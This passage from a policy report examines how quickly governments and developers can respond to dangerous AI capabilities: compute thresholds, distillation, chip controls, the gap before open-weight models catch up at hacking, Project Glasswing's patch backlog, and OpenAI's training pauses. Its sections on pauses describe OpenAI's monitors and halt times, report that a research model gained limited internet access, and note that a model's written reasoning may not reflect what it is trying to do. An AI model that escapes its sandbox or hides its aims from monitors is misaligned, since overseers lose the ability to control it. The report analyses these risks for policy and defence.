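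Where a law already exists, changing the threshold would probably take 6 to 12 months, allowing a few months for drafting. A new law would take one to six years, depending on whether it only required disclosure or also gave officials the power to refuse. Either way, regulators depend on developers to report their computation, since many now keep it secret. A threshold also wouldn't affect models that already exist. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes the same point about chip controls, which may slow the training of future models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

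### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and often the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The weaker model can then gain abilities with far less computation than the stronger model's developer used to discover them.

A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it further on ten billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would add only 1.8 × 10²¹, less than a thousandth as much. A developer could thus benefit from a model far above the EU's threshold while staying well below it.

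To distill a stronger model, a developer needs a good model of its own, access to the stronger one, and chips to serve the result to customers. Distillation also works best on abilities that show up in the stronger model's answers. It is still a serious problem for anyone hoping that less computing power will mean less ability. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported in November that one US official saw this as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

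### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

There is strong evidence that Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. Chinese developers have also struggled to replace foreign chips with local ones. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that of 22 notable models developed solely in China, only two were trained with Chinese chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

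*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with more efficient software and the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Skeptics of compute controls cite achievements like this one. DeepSeek's work was ingenious, but it mostly shows that the 2022 rule was badly drawn. It is weaker evidence against controls in general than it seems, because the H800 was sold legally and gave up little except connection speed.

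A better argument for the skeptics is that the lag in ability is small compared with the gap in computing power. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. If efficiency doubles every eight months, Chinese developers would need about 23 months of extra progress to make up the difference. Yet AISI puts open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, only four to seven months behind in hacking. This is probably partly because of distillation and published research, and partly because American computing power is divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers.

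Another objection is that the controls encourage China to make its own chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that such restrictions encourage domestic production, along with smuggling and research into methods that need less computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. However, China set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of these controls, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

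The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by months rather than years, though nobody can observe how the developers would have done without the controls. The next two years will be a better test, since Huawei's stockpile is running out and renting chips abroad has become harder.

### Mechanisms built into chips and data centers

Smuggling and secret rental succeed because officials can't see where chips go. Export controls provide no way to check how buyers use chips after a sale, detect shipments through third countries, or stop restricted buyers from renting or combining weaker chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on someone being able to do all three.

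Mechanisms built into chips could be used to check where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. More ambitious designs would record how much computation a chip performs, or stop it from working without a renewed permit. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would have the Commerce Department set standards for such mechanisms.

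There is little direct evidence on how long controls built into chips would take to have an effect, so this estimate is based on ordinary chip development. Design time depends on whether a control needs new circuits. If it doesn't, design can be quick. Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down version of an existing chip, within a month of the rule that made it necessary. A control that needs new circuits has to wait for a new generation of chips. Nvidia is shipping its Rubin chips now and expects to ship the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. If Feynman's design is already too far along to change, the control might have to wait until about 2030. Designing a control that needs new circuits would therefore take two to four years, and manufacturing would add about three months.

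Chips with the mechanism would soon supply most of the world's computing power if the stock keeps growing. Suppose every new chip has the mechanism and the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. New chips would then supply 60 percent of the total (1 − 1/2.5) after one year and 84 percent after two. But the old chips would still work, and people who wanted to hide what they were doing would seek them out. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that is 220,000, a third of what smugglers are thought to have taken into China.

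Together, these stages would probably take 3 to 6 years for mechanisms that need new circuits. At a rough guess, a software update for chips that can already support a location check might take 6 to 18 months, but smugglers would have a strong reason not to install it.

Checks at data centers could come sooner because they need no new hardware. Operators already know how much computing power each customer rents, but they may not know who owns the customer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore calls for identity checks like those banks carry out, which would also let the US government see how much of this computing power Chinese companies use. The November rule gives operators 90 days to get a license or cut off the customers it covers. With a rule already in force, identity checks could probably begin within three to twelve months.

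## Restricted access, software fixes and pauses: responses that take days to months

New laws and chip controls usually take a year or more to have an effect, but a developer can limit who uses a dangerous model, or stop training the next one, within days. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks. A few months of warning is enough to start these measures. Their effect depends partly on how soon someone else builds a similar model and gives it away.

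### The window before open-weight models catch up

The preparation window is the time between when an ability first appears in a closed model, which its developer hosts and controls, and when it first appears in an open-weight model. While only closed models have the ability, developers can watch for misuse, block it and ban the people responsible. After a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. During the window, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have equally capable models.

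In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the window for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched the best closed models of February. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it covers few simulated networks, and because a model may stall because it lacks persistence rather than hacking skill.

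The estimate rests on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI made no special effort to maximize either model's performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate also doesn't show how long open-weight developers will take to match the jump of April 2026. Attackers who wait for an open-weight model pay less. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

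Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. This doesn't show that the window has stopped shrinking, because the two groups used different tests and models. The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark, which would suggest that there was no window, but Epoch AI had already concluded in June that CyberGym was probably saturated.

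A window of four to seven months starting with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 would have closed between early August and early November. It may have stayed open longer. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, and six to seven months before that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

### Who got access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to make use of this window. The company kept Mythos Preview off general sale and offered it to organizations that could use it to secure their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

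*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), observed that the first group appeared to exclude the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Their products run power grids and water plants. On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These organizations joined eight weeks into a window that might last only four months.

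A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the public version, Claude Fable 5, passes requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Approved partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On June 2 Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. One difficulty was making them precise enough to allow legitimate security work. Sending all such requests to a weaker model avoids that difficulty but keeps the strongest abilities from defenders outside the program. In October, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic opened an expanded program that lets security professionals apply for three levels of access.

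### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported on May 22 that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It publishes running totals for the open-source work. The table compares the figures on its November dashboard with those for May, some of which come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

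| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the 4,458 reports still open in November, though some of those will turn out not to be real flaws.

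The security firm VulnCheck counted fewer fixes. It found 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). The higher figure seems the better measure of repairs, but it still leaves seven out of eight reported flaws open.

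VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2, while duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck treats the duplicates as evidence of failure, but they could also mean that other people are finding the same flaws and have already fixed some of them. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which KIberblick thinks may explain its harsh tone.

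Both counts exclude flaws that the partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a weaker Claude model to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that companies can repair their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

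People also have to check the reports. Anthropic pays outside security firms for this, but by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. Anthropic (2026) calls human review the rate-limiting step. The company has therefore sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which shifts the checking to these volunteers. The maintainer of the curl code library received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

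AI could speed up the repairs, but it is not yet reliable. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately chose complex flaws, so the models may do better on ordinary ones.

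### The wait for users to install fixes

A software fix works only once it is installed. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the credit-rating company Moody's, in which organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days to patch others. The data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Organizations patch industrial systems even more slowly. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organizations in which only 15 percent patched such systems at least monthly, partly because patching can interrupt operations.

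Anthropic says that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Adding the median of 107 days for installation gives about four months. If maintainers instead take the full 90 days that the software industry customarily allows before a flaw becomes public, the total is about six and a half months. The preparation window is four to seven months, so a typical organization might just be protected in time if someone finds and reports the flaw at the very start. The half of organizations that take longer than the median to install a patch may not be.

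How much the delay matters depends on how soon attackers strike. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) found that, of 332 exploited flaws, 36 percent were attacked within a day of publication and 85 percent within 30 days. But Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) found a median of 272 days from publication to confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in a US government catalog. CrowdSec counts from the first attack its own network detects, whereas official confirmation may come much later and the catalog includes many old flaws. IAPS cites a third source, in which the average time fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. That fall is probably exaggerated, because flaws published in April that are first exploited a year later can't yet be counted.

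Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had also turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A program that leads to many more published fixes could therefore put people who are slow to install them in greater danger.

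Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November, over double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the year's flaws, of which attackers have exploited two. That is below the usual share, but many of the 442 are recent and attackers have had little time to use them.

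### OpenAI's pauses

A developer can act faster on its own models than on software used around the world. OpenAI paused work several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

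The larger pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume once that work had new controls. On August 7, OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

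A second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the pause in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

OpenAI has also made it quicker to stop a single job. Under the August rules, it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm that it is a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. A central system can then stop the job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The whole process should take about an hour. In July, OpenAI's first alert connected to Hugging Face came eight days after the intrusion began.

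The change in the default may matter more than the speed. In June, on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop. This will produce more unnecessary pauses, but a pause of a few hours does little harm compared with a break-in. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of the amount used by the work it covers. Pausing also depends on the monitors noticing something. They rely partly on models' written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning is not always an accurate account of what a model is trying to do.

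A pause by one company does little to slow the field. OpenAI's pauses in August and September lasted about 25 days in total. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and that neither company was stopping development. OpenAI's pauses were useful mainly because it spent the time securing its systems.

### Resilience or preventing spread

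Narayanan and Kapoor objected to licensing because it could keep capable models from attackers only briefly. If they are right, governments might do better to accept that dangerous abilities will spread and use the time until then to make society harder to harm. For hacking, this means repairing software, installing fixes faster and preparing to recover from attacks. IAPS recommends paying open-source maintainers to fix flaws, running a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment, and requiring government suppliers to build more secure software.

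This approach doesn't need an accurate forecast. Software repaired because of a false alarm is still more secure, whereas restricting a model because of one does harm for no benefit. Resilience also protects against attackers who use models that no government knows about. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", since a program contains a limited number of flaws and AI can now help find them. That is more plausible for a browser with a full-time security team than for a hospital running old equipment.

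The two approaches are compatible, and IAPS supports export controls as well. Each month that governments or developers delay the spread of an ability leaves another month for repairs. Restricting access to a closed model may also extend the window, because competitors get fewer of its answers to distill. Even Z.ai, a Chinese open-weight developer, briefly limited initial access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners.

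But the window may become too short for this work. If it falls below four months, a typical organization would not have time to install a fix even for a flaw that defenders found on the first day. Governments would then have to start before the closed model appeared, using the trend in earlier test results as their warning. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) report in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws, so governments could also achieve more by directing repairs to those first. And since people already find flaws faster than they can repair them, more money for finding flaws would help less than money for maintainers and for organizations that are slow to install fixes. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn wants the industry to use the time left to repair its software, and also considers getting fixes installed the hard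 part.

Some systems can't be repaired no matter how much time defenders have. IAPS points out that industrial sites often run equipment whose manufacturers no longer issue fixes, so operators have to isolate or replace it. Biological defenses take even longer to prepare. Pfizer applied for authorization of its COVID-19 vaccine ten months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and producing enough doses took longer. Open-weight models also offer little resistance to misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with potentially harmful uses. The case for delaying a model's spread is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, even though there is less evidence of what attackers could do with a model in biology.
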